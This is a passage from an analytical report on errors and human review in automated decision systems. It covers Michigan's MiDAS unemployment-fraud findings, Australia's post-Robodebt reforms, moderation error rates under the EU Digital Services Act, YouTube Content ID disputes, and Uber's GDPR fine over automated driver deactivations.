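Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of unemployment insurance fraud, or about 2,300 a month. People who later sued the state described a process much like Robodebt's. They said the software spread the quarterly wages an employer reported evenly over the weeks, compared the result with what the person had reported, and then sent a questionnaire to the person's online account. Many people had stopped checking their accounts when their benefits ended. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system found them guilty of fraud.

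Michigan's state auditor found in April 2016 that the unemployment agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). By the time people learned of the fraud finding against them, the state might already have taken part of their wages or tax refund.

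Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that in the first large review, the state re-examined 22,427 of the cases and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) used that figure in its headline as the share of the state's fraud findings that were wrong, but it covers only the cases in that review. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers about 28,000 further cases, and by May the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed. The difference between the two rates is far too large to be due to chance, so the first batch was not representative of the rest.

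By August 2017 the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which the person had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70% (WKAR, 2017). If these totals include the first batch, the agency reversed about 58% of the others. A reversal doesn't always mean the person had received the right amount, because fraud requires intent and people also make honest mistakes on their claims.

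These reviews also allow a comparison of contested and uncontested findings. Open Minds cites a 92% error rate from the state auditor, but adds that fraud was affirmed in only 8% of appeals, so the 92% appears to be the share of appealed findings that were reversed. The later reviews reversed 70% of the findings against people who had not appealed. In this case, the high reversal rate on appeal did indicate a serious fault in the uncontested findings too.

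Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began refunding more than $20.8 million, and the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people. In February 2017 the agency reached an agreement in a lawsuit over fraud cases decided by computer. It said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) that it would keep revising its forms to explain people's rights clearly and keep delaying collection while an appeal was pending. The state paid $20 million to settle a class action in 2022, according to Bridge Michigan.

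Bridge Michigan reported in 2021 that Michigan now requires staff to review every fraud accusation. Spending half an hour on each of the 53,633 cases would have taken about 26,800 hours and cost about $1.3 million at $50 an hour. The refunds and the class action settlement came to more than thirty times that amount. The reviews would have helped only if staff had looked for their own evidence, such as weekly pay records. An officer who saw only an averaged wage and an unanswered questionnaire would have had little reason to reject the system's finding.

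### What random audits would have shown

Michigan was already auditing random unemployment insurance cases when MiDAS made its fraud findings. Under a federal programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement, every state draws weekly random samples of benefit payments and denied claims, totalling several hundred cases a year. For each case, an investigator reviews the agency's records, questions the claimant, checks the facts with employers and others, and then decides whether the payment or denial was correct. The US Department of Labor uses the results to estimate how often states pay the wrong amount.

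However, the programme had no separate sample of fraud findings, so it could not estimate how many of them were wrong. It sampled new payments and refusals of new claims, and a finding of fraud in benefits paid a year earlier is neither. Investigators may conclude that a sampled payment resulted from fraud, but this checks for improper payments rather than false accusations. Some fraud findings may have entered the sample of denials because they also disqualified the person from further benefits.

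A very small sample would have been enough to reveal the problem. If 70% of findings were wrong, an investigator who checked ten at random would find seven errors on average, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be less than one in 500. A random sample of 100 cases would have put the error rate between about 61% and 79%. At a full day's work per case, checking those 100 would have taken 800 hours, a small fraction of the time needed to check every finding.

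However, checking a sample helps only if someone acts on the result. In 2014, Australia compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated manually. This provided the same kind of evidence as a random audit of MiDAS would have, but the government launched Robodebt anyway.

### Australia's reforms by October 2026

The Australian Government accepted, or accepted in principle, all 56 of the inquiry's recommendations. It has since replaced the tribunal, but still has no general law on automated government decisions.

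The Administrative Review Tribunal took over in October 2024. Kyrou, a judge who headed the old tribunal, described five changes while the law was still a bill. The tribunal must publish any decision that its president thinks reaches a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for policy. The president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies. A new panel can hear important cases, and most tribunal members must take its rulings into account in similar ones. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing. The law also re-established the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body that lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget.

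Kyrou believes that with these powers the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017 at the latest. That seems plausible, since Carney's decision would have reached the president and probably the public. But Kyrou acknowledges that the department could have avoided a ruling by the panel by offering to settle, much as it tried to do with Masterton. The duty to report systemic problems is a better safeguard against that, because settling one case doesn't remove the pattern from the tribunal's records. All of this still depends on enough people applying for review. Agencies must also be willing to learn from the cases they lose, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* urges all of them to do.

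The inquiry also recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. Under that framework, people would have a clear route to review, and agencies would explain their systems in plain language and open their rules to independent experts. In July 2026 the government said it would develop a framework for federal agencies (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). The Attorney-General is leading the work. Separately, the Information Commissioner has been preparing guidance on transparency in automated decisions, according to LSJ, a journal for lawyers.

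Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* says the bill would carry out both recommendations and make transparency, human oversight and review rights mandatory. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still developing and consulting on its own safeguards.

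For some current automated decisions, a person may not decide the outcome even after a successful review. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), reviewers, including those at the new tribunal, can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. A new assessment can correct a mistake in the information about a person, but if the fault is in the system's rules, as it was in Robodebt, applying the same rules again will repeat the error.

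## Content removal on online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) already gives people whose posts a platform removes the review rights that Australia is still debating. It requires platforms to explain each removal and to publish indicators of how often their software is wrong. People can contest a decision with the platform and then with an outside body, including a decision to leave up a post they reported. Appeals can therefore reveal errors in both directions, unlike in health insurance, where patients had no reason to report a wrongful approval.

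TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies about 35 billion uploads in three months. Watching each for 30 seconds would take some 700,000 full-time staff. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*).

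Large platforms use software to compare uploads with digital fingerprints of material they have already banned, and models trained on earlier human decisions to detect new violations. The software removes some posts itself and sends doubtful ones to a person. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review.

### Reasons for each restriction

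Article 17 of the Act requires a platform to send a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their post, stops payments for it, or suspends their account because of illegal content or a breach of the platform's rules. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or rule the platform relied on, and the ways to contest it. It must also disclose whether software detected the post or made the decision. Bulk commercial spam is exempt.

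Notifying the person who posted raises awareness in the request formula (awareness × filing × reversal when wrong). It helps most with demotion, because people notice when a post is gone but can't easily tell when a platform is showing it to fewer readers. The platform must also tell a person who reported a post as illegal what it decided. Someone who is harmed by a post but never sees or reports it gets no notice.

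### How a platform estimates its error rate

Under Article 15, platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms report twice a year and break the indicators down by language. The Act does not define accuracy, and definitions vary even within one company.

Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) describes how Google measured the accuracy of its moderation software on Google Maps, where users post reviews, photographs and facts about places. Google drew a random sample of all contributions from the first half of 2025, and people judged whether each one broke the rules. Google then counted how often the software had made the same decision, treating the human judgment as correct. The software was right in 88% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 92%. A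 sample of about 130 contributions would give an interval about that wide. Accuracy ranged from 72% for Maltese to 94% for Greek and Norwegian.

The 88% covers both kinds of mistake, so it doesn't show how many of the errors were genuine reviews that the software removed and how many were fake ones that it published. The first number matters to a user whose review has disappeared, and the second to a restaurant owner who gets many fake reviews.

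A system can have several very different error rates. Suppose people upload a million posts, of which 10,000 break the rules. The software removes 9,000 posts, 8,100 of them correctly, so it wrongly removes 900 and misses 1,900.

- Of all its decisions, 0.28% are wrong.
- Of its removals, 10% are wrong.
- Of the posts that break the rules, it misses 19%.
- If 2% of the people whose posts it wrongly removed complain and win, the platform reverses 0.2% of its removals.

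A platform could truthfully publish any of these as an error rate. The table shows what Google and TikTok published. The TikTok figure comes from Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

| Service and period | What the company counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps, Jan–Jun 2025 | Automated decisions that people disagreed with, in a random sample | 12% |
| Google ads, Jan–Jun 2025 | Automated decisions overturned after human review | 0.17% |
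| Google Play apps, Jan–Jun 2025 | Automated actions reversed after an appeal | under 1% |
| Google Shopping, Jan–Jun 2025 | Actions overturned after an appeal | under 0.05% |
| YouTube, Apr–Jun 2025 (worldwide) | Views that went to videos breaking the rules, in a sample of views | 0.14–0.15% |
| TikTok, Jul–Dec 2025 | Automated decisions not later confirmed as accurate | 2.4% |

Google Maps has by far the worst figure in the table, probably in large part because it is the only one Google obtained by checking a random sample of the software's decisions. The Shopping figure depends on how many people appeal. Merchants and other users appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated actions on Google Shopping, and Google overturned 71% of the appealed actions whose cases it closed in the period. That reversal rate does not measure how often the software was wrong across all actions. If the overturned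 actions were indeed mistakes, their share of all actions is a minimum for the error rate, which could be 0.05% or 5%.

YouTube's figure measures how much prohibited material viewers see before the platform removes it. Wrongful removals can't raise the figure, and YouTube could lower it by removing every doubtful video. A platform judged only by this figure would therefore have an incentive to remove too much.

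TikTok's software removed about 105 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025. If the 2.4% error rate comes from a random sample, about 2.5 million of those removals were wrong. If it counts only successful complaints, at least 2.5 million were wrong. Worldwide, TikTok reinstated 8.4 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, equal to 4.8% of the videos it removed in that quarter. This is twice the EU rate of 2.4%, but it includes removals by people and covers only videos.

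Totals are also hard to compare over time. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a summary of an earlier report, lists about 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. The total for the next six months was 112 million, but this was the first total to include comments.

### Complaints to the platform

Article 20 gives both the person who posted the content and anyone who reported it at least six months to complain to the platform about its decision, free of charge. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. The platform can still fully automate the first decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions from the start when they seriously affect a person.

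The Act therefore reserves human review mostly for contested decisions, which keeps the workload manageable. If people contested 1% of TikTok's 105 million automated removals and each complaint took five minutes, the reviews would take about 88,000 hours over six months, or the work of about 105 people. Reviewing every automated removal would take about 10,500 people, nearly three times TikTok's entire moderation staff for the EU.

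A free complaint process helps users little if the form is hard to find or gives the reviewer nothing new to consider. In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, made a preliminary finding that Meta had not given users a compliant way to challenge moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The Commission objected that Facebook and Instagram users did not appear able to add an explanation or evidence to their appeals. A reviewer who sees only the post and the rule is likely to repeat the first decision, particularly when the post's meaning depends on context, as with satire or news footage of violence.

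### Disputes outside the platform

Article 21 lets people take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body must be free for users or charge only a nominal fee. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and a user who loses does not have to reimburse the platform unless they clearly acted in bad faith. A user therefore risks almost nothing by filing, unlike the Texas school districts that paid for unsuccessful requests.

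Dispute settlement bodies could have a reason to favour users, because users choose which body hears the dispute, and a body that often sides with them may attract more cases and fees. The Act limits this incentive by requiring the bodies to be independent and by capping the fees they charge platforms at their costs. A platform may also ignore the outcome, because the bodies' decisions aren't binding.

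Appeals Centre Europe is an out-of-court dispute settlement body that is free for users and hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, about 12,400 of which were eligible. The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content and decides whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform does not send the content within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour.

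The table shows the decisions it had made by the end of March. The default figure for suspensions is roughly the total minus the figures for the other two types.

| Dispute about | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned | Decided by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | under 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| A removed post | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| A post left up | over 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
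| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

Users won 88% of all decisions if defaults are included, but a default doesn't show whether the platform was wrong. The 59% rate without defaults may also mislead, because platforms influence which cases the centre can examine. A platform could lower its reversal rate by sending content only when it expected to win. Independent review almost never takes place for account suspensions, arguably the harshest penalty a platform can impose. Meta sent content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes.

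The centre says that platforms sometimes claim they cannot locate the content, or send only the text of the user's profile. A YouTube spokesperson gave another reason in *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, an October 2025 news report, saying that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed before it could share user data. YouTube and the centre have since agreed on how to share data, and YouTube has sent its first cases.

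A default decision puts little pressure on a platform, because the platform can still leave the account suspended. In court, a party that fails to produce evidence usually faces an order it must obey. Here, a platform that withholds the content mainly just has to pay the fee. If it hands the content over, it could have to pay the same fee and also be found to have broken its own rules.

Much of the centre's work comes from organisations. About half of the decisions it made after seeing the content (1,433 of 2,907) concerned posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. Civil society groups submit such posts in bulk, partly to collect evidence of wider failures, which is a form of "fire alarm" oversight by organised interests. For example, the Slovak association digiQ submitted posts attacking Roma, migrants and religious minorities, most of which had escaped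 automated filters or never been assessed. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the digiQ cases whose content it reviewed.

Groups probably pick clear violations, but a platform could use their cases to look for the same fault in posts that nobody reported. There is little sign that platforms do this. After more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from digiQ and two similar groups, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. The centre also takes 65 days on average to decide, and by then most people who were going to see a post have probably seen it.

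Few users take their case to a certified dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe received 1,738 eligible disputes about TikTok in the year. Even if all had concerned removals, that would be fewer than one for every 60,000 items TikTok removed in the second half of 2025 alone. In its *Transparency Report* (2025), the centre complained that platforms were keeping dispute bodies "Europe's best-kept secret". Other certified bodies also hear disputes, but they would have to receive vastly more of them for disputes to be common relative to removals.

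### Copyright claims on YouTube

In YouTube's Content ID system, software makes billions of copyright decisions, and when an uploader disputes one, the copyright owner is the first to review it. Copyright owners give YouTube reference copies of their music and videos, and the software compares every upload with them. If it finds a match, it issues a claim. The owner chooses in advance whether a claim blocks the video, diverts its advertising revenue or only tracks how many people watch it. The system operates worldwide and predates the Digital Services Act.

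TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that uploaders disputed 12.8 million of that year's claims, or 0.51%, and that 67% of disputes ended in their favour. Uploaders therefore won about 8.7 million disputes, equal to 0.35% of all claims.

A dispute goes to the copyright owner, who has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or ask YouTube to remove the video. If the owner does nothing, the claim expires, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*. An uploader may therefore win a dispute because the owner admitted a mistake or because nobody thought the case worth answering. An owner may also uphold a mistaken claim, since an owner who earns money from a claim has a reason to keep it. Uploaders who appealed after the owner rejected their dispute won 75% of the time.

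### What a dispute rate of 0.5% can show

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same numbers since YouTube first published them in 2021. YouTube emphasized how few claims people disputed. Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, a commentary on the data, took them as evidence that the system blocks lawful videos.

Neither reading shows how many claims are wrong, because almost all claims are undisputed. Suppose that the 8.7 million claims that fell away in 2025 were all mistaken and that all other disputed claims were correct. YouTube would publish the same dispute figures whether 0.1% or 5% of the undisputed claims were also wrong. At 0.1%, there would be 2.5 million more errors, and disputes would have corrected 78% of the total. At 5%, there would be about 125 million more, and disputes would have corrected only 6.5%.

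Most uploaders may have no complaint. Many use other people's music, and copyright owners chose to take advertising revenue in over 90% of Content ID claims, which usually leaves the video online. Someone who posts a wedding video without expecting to earn money from it loses little. People contest decisions more often when they lose more. In 2025, uploaders contested 9.9% of removals that copyright owners requested through YouTube's public web form, nearly twenty times the rate for Content ID. Such a removal takes the video offline and can put a copyright strike on the channel. However, the form also attracts more abuse. YouTube judged over 6% of the requests likely to be false claims of ownership, so the higher rate reflects less accurate requests as well as greater losses for uploaders.

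In 2024, uploaders on YouTube disputed 1.13% of claims that copyright owners made by hand and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Owners probably make claims by hand in harder cases that the software could not match, so the lower rate for automated claims may not mean that the software is more accurate than people at finding matches. The comparison between human and machine essay scores in Texas has the same weakness.

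Fear of a penalty stops some people from disputing a claim. A Content ID claim is not a copyright strike and usually doesn't affect the rest of the channel, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*. But if the uploader keeps contesting the claim, the copyright owner can respond with a formal removal request, and if YouTube finds the request valid, the channel receives a strike. Three strikes can end the channel. A creator who earns a living from YouTube may therefore prefer to lose the income from one video, even when their use of the material is legal.

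EFF's white paper on Content ID, quoted in Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online*, explains that creators depend so heavily on YouTube that they "avoid any action which would put their account in jeopardy". They accept the loss of advertising revenue, re-edit lawful videos until the filter lets them through, or leave out material they were entitled to use. EFF campaigns against such filters, and creators' testimony can't show how common the fear is, but it does show that some uploaders don't dispute claims they think are wrong. Counts of claims also miss the material that creators leave out beforehand.

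The figures for later stages are consistent with this but don't prove it. Copyright owners won about 4.2 million disputes in 2025, but only 10,698 claims reached the last stage, where YouTube restores the video unless the owner sues. Owners sued in fewer than 1% of those cases. Some of the uploaders who didn't reach that stage had won on appeal, some had accepted that the claim was right, and others may have feared a strike.

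Researchers can measure errors without waiting for disputes by uploading videos whose copyright status they already know, much like planting known cancers among a radiologist's X-rays. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode and compared the system's response with the rights in each work. They judged the matching technology to be advanced and then examined the institutional arrangements around it. Those arrangements matter because software can recognise a recording correctly and still issue a wrong claim if the person who registered it doesn't own it or the copyright has expired.

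YouTube could also have people check a random sample of undisputed claims. If 5% of 1,000 sampled claims turned out to be wrong, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.8% to 6.5%, which would rule out an error rate of 1%. Each check might take an hour, because the reviewer would have to establish who owns the work and whether a licence or legal exception applies. At that rate, the sample would take 1,000 hours, or about seven months' work for one person. The system issues 2.5 billion claims a year.

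## Suspending and dismissing workers by software: Uber, the EU and California

A mistaken copyright claim does most YouTube uploaders little harm, but an Uber driver loses all income from the app as soon as the company deactivates their account. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €825 million because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts without a person reviewing the cases first. The authority relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, and Uber has appealed. A newer EU directive requires a person to make such decisions about anyone who works through a digital platform. California adopted its own law in September 2026, but it excludes gig workers such as Uber drivers.

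### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal ends a contract, so it has a legal effect. A suspension that stops someone's income can be similarly significant. A company may still use software to score its workers or flag suspicious behaviour, as long as the software doesn't make the decision that follows. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, points out that Article 22 applies whether or not anyone calls the software AI. It also covers a fixed rule that suspends every driver below a certain rating.

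Three exceptions allow a company to decide by software alone: if doing so is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

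A company can therefore comply in two main ways. It can have a person review and decide each case before anything happens, so that the decision is no longer solely automated and falls outside the article. Or it can rely on an exception, let the software decide, and have a person available to workers who object. Without an exception, having a person available only afterwards is not enough. If software locks a driver out on Monday and an employee restores the account on Thursday, the driver has lost three days' income to a decision that no person made. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, an analysis by a compliance company, says that an appeal is a remedy and doesn't make the original decision any less automated.

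Employers have trouble using the consent exception, because a worker who fears losing the job can't freely refuse. The contract exception depends on what counts as necessary. A platform may argue that it can't manage thousands of drivers without automatic decisions. A driver may reply that a person could have made the same decision, so the automation was convenient but not necessary.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the article in the platforms' favor. According to PPC Land, the proposal would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are permitted. It would also let a company decide by software alone even when a person could have made the decision. Companies could then rely more often on reviewing decisions afterward, which is cheaper for them because most people never ask for a review.

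### How Uber deactivated drivers

The case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to France's data protection regulator on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch regulator led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

Uber's software tracked how drivers behaved on the road and how customers rated them. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, covers the Dutch regulator's decision of 17 August. The software temporarily suspended some drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip they did not intend to complete. The regulator also found that the software permanently deactivated some drivers whose ratings stayed low.

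The case covers decisions made from 2018 to 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account of the case, says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said they "should have been looked at first by a human being".

The second breach concerned what Uber told drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* cites Article 13 of the GDPR, which lists what a company must tell people when it collects their data. Kaamel cites a press report that the authority considered Uber's reasons for deactivating drivers too vague for them to understand or challenge the decision. For example, a driver who knows only that the system suspected fraud can't explain that the detour on 3 May avoided a closed bridge. In the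 request formula, poor reasons make drivers less likely to file a request and less likely to get the decision reversed, even though every driver notices at once that the app has stopped working.

Neither breach depends on how many suspensions were mistaken. Uber would have broken Article 22 even if every suspended driver had been cheating. The published accounts of the case don't include an error rate.

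The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 1.85% of that, and the legal maximum is 4%, or €1.78 billion.

### Uber's objections

Uber calls the fine disproportionate and disputes some of the facts. It says it never automated permanent deactivations, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and the case affected few drivers. It also says it stopped the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the deactivations for low ratings in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). Uber says its current policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute a suspension.

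The disagreement about permanent deactivations is factual, and Uber's records should help settle it. If staff reviewed these cases, the records should show who opened each file, when, and what they looked at before Uber closed the account. The authority had not published its full decision when Kaamel wrote its analysis, so outsiders could not see what records Uber had produced or whether it had relied on any of the three exceptions.

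Uber says that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one ground for deactivation, and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The low number is a fair argument for a smaller fine, but it also shows how little time human review would have taken, since one person spending an hour on each of those cases would have finished in about three weeks.

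Uber's point about brief suspensions is stronger, because a driver locked out for ten minutes has arguably not suffered a significant effect. But suspensions that are "usually brief" can include some very long ones. If 95% lasted an hour and 5% lasted two weeks, the average would be almost 18 hours, and the two-week suspensions would account for nearly all the lost income.

Platforms also have a practical reason to suspend first and review later, because a driver who is cheating can keep overcharging customers while the case waits for a reviewer. Suppose that during a two-hour wait, an honest driver who is suspended loses €40, and a dishonest driver who keeps working overcharges customers by €20. Suspending at once then does less harm overall if fewer than a third of the flags are wrong. A platform making this argument would have to know its error rate, and it could reduce both losses by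 hiring enough reviewers to answer within minutes. The argument doesn't apply to low ratings, because a driver whose ratings have been poor for months can work another day while someone reads the file.

Uber's current dispute process may help drivers, but it can't make the earlier decisions lawful unless an exception applied to them. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) draws the milder lesson that a person must remain available to step in when someone objects. That advice is safe only for a company that has already established that an exception applies.

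The appeal could take years. PPC Land reports that Uber is still contesting two earlier fines that arose from the same French complaint: €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States. It also cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

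The fine does not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them request their data from Uber, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. The authority ruled six years after the complaint, by which time Uber had ended both practices. The complaint may have helped change how Uber treats other drivers, but it did not get anyone back to work quickly. A human rights organisation had to bring it, much as organised groups often bring complaints about hate speech under the Digital Services Act.

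### When a human reviewer counts

The authority found that nobody at Uber had been involved in the decisions it examined. Courts in Amsterdam had already dealt with a harder case. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, while drivers said the staff had only confirmed what the software proposed.

Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued after Uber accused them of fraud and closed their accounts. According to All Global News' *Uber 'Robo-Firing' Case Dismissed, Ola Faces Algorithmic Deduction Inquiry*, Uber said that software only detected possible fraud, which a specialist team then investigated under internal protocols. The district court accepted this in 2021 and rejected the claim that the dismissals were automated.

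In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown that its employees played much more than a symbolic part in the decisions. The court also ruled largely in favour of drivers who had sued Ola, another ride-hailing company. The drivers in these cases wanted access to their data and an explanation of how the companies had made decisions about them. Whether a decision was automated mattered because the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

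Uber did not give the drivers their explanation even after they won. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had failed to comply with the order. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that Uber had to pay two drivers €584,000 in penalties, with more accruing at €4,000 a day. Much of that dispute concerned the automatic flags that had triggered the staff reviews. An employee who opens a file marked as probable fraud already suspects the driver, and the driver can't easily dispel that suspicion without knowing what raised the flag.

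These rulings shift attention from whether a person took part to whether that person could have changed the result. According to Kaamel's summary, European guidelines on Article 22 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to examine the relevant data in the individual case. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 adds that reviewers must overrule the software when the case warrants it.

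Hennis (2026), a consultant, proposes three practical tests of human review in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*. The reviewer must be able to reach a different outcome, and must do so often enough to prove it. The reviewer must see why the software flagged this person, not just that a score crossed a threshold. The reviewer must also have the time, training and standing to disagree with the software, even when a manager would prefer they didn't. Hennis also argues that an employer who buys software can't leave this duty to the supplier, because the employer makes the decision about the worker.

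How often a reviewer overrules the software is a poor measure of how carefully they look, although these tests seem sensible. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer has a 13% chance of finding nothing to overrule in 200 cases. A careless reviewer of worse software might overrule it more often. An employer could get better evidence by planting known errors, as Evans and colleagues planted cancers among X-rays. Records of how long each review took would also help expose the worst practices, such as the 1.2-second reviews that ProPublica found at Cigna.

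Another weakness of human review on request is that many people don't know they can ask for it. According to PPC Land, a survey by the Dutch authority found that almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware of this right. If those people never ask, review on request can correct at most a little over 60% of errors, even if everyone else asks and reviewers make no mistakes.

### The Platform Work Directive

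The EU's 2024 directive on platform work covers people who get work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Articles 10 and 11 require a human decision in every serious case, review on request, and periodic evaluation of the whole system.

Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account. Those overseeing the software must have the competence and authority to override it. This is mandatory review of a class of adverse decisions, and it is stricter than Article 22 because a platform can't avoid it by relying on a contract or consent. It would therefore still protect Uber drivers if the Commission's proposal to loosen Article 22 became law, whereas a warehouse worker employed in the ordinary way would have only Article 22.

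Article 11 requires the platform to give reasons for such a decision. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must in principle send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. This second check is useful even though a person made the first decision, because the worker may have evidence the platform lacked, such as a photograph of the closed bridge. But a driver who earns €600 a week through the app could lose €1,200 while waiting for the reply, so the person making the first decision has to prevent most of the harm.

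Article 10 also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how decisions that software makes or supports affect workers. These evaluations can reveal faults that neither a reviewer nor a driver would notice in a single case. Suppose customers rate drivers with a foreign accent slightly lower, so that 3% of these drivers fall below the minimum rating in a year, compared with 2% of other drivers. A reviewer who checks one such driver's case sees a low rating and a correctly applied rule. The driver sees the same thing and cannot tell that other drivers get better ratings for the same service.

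With 2,000 drivers in each group, the platform would expect to deactivate about 60 in one and 40 in the other. That gap is about twice the typical chance variation, enough to justify a closer look. With a sample of 200 from each group, it would expect 6 deactivations in one and 4 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small random sample can therefore be large enough to estimate an error rate but far too small to compare groups. Platforms already store every driver's ratings and deactivations, so they can compare all drivers without paying people to read the files.

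In the evaluation, the platform reports on its own conduct, a weakness that Lupia and McCubbins identified in agencies' reports to Congress. The evaluation also comes too late to help a driver who lost an account 18 months earlier, unless the platform reopens the affected cases.

How well the directive works will depend heavily on how each country enforces it. Requiring a person to decide could easily lead to the same rubber-stamping that the Amsterdam court criticised, because a platform whose staff spent ten seconds on each suspension could still truthfully say that a person made every decision.

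### California's SB 947

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. If an employer relies primarily on software's output to discipline or dismiss a worker, a person must corroborate that output. The table compares the law with the two European rules.

| Rule | Who it covers | Before the decision | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone whom an automated decision seriously affects | A person must be meaningfully involved, unless an exception applies | Human review on request under the contract and consent exceptions |
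| Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms | A person must decide to restrict, suspend or end an account | Reasons, and a written reply to a request for review within two weeks |
| SB 947 | Workers in California, but not gig workers | A person must corroborate discipline or dismissal based primarily on software | Limited scope for private enforcement |

The word "primarily" makes the Californian rule broader than Article 22 in one respect. If a manager considers a case and then dismisses someone mainly because of a productivity score, the manager's involvement may take the decision outside Article 22, but SB 947 still requires corroboration. The word will also cause disputes, because an employer can say the score was only one of several factors, and the worker rarely knows how much weight it carried.

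SB 947 excludes gig workers, the people whom software can most easily cut off from work. It will not protect a driver in Los Angeles whose account Uber suspends, whereas a driver in Paris will have the protection of both Article 22 and the directive once France has implemented it.

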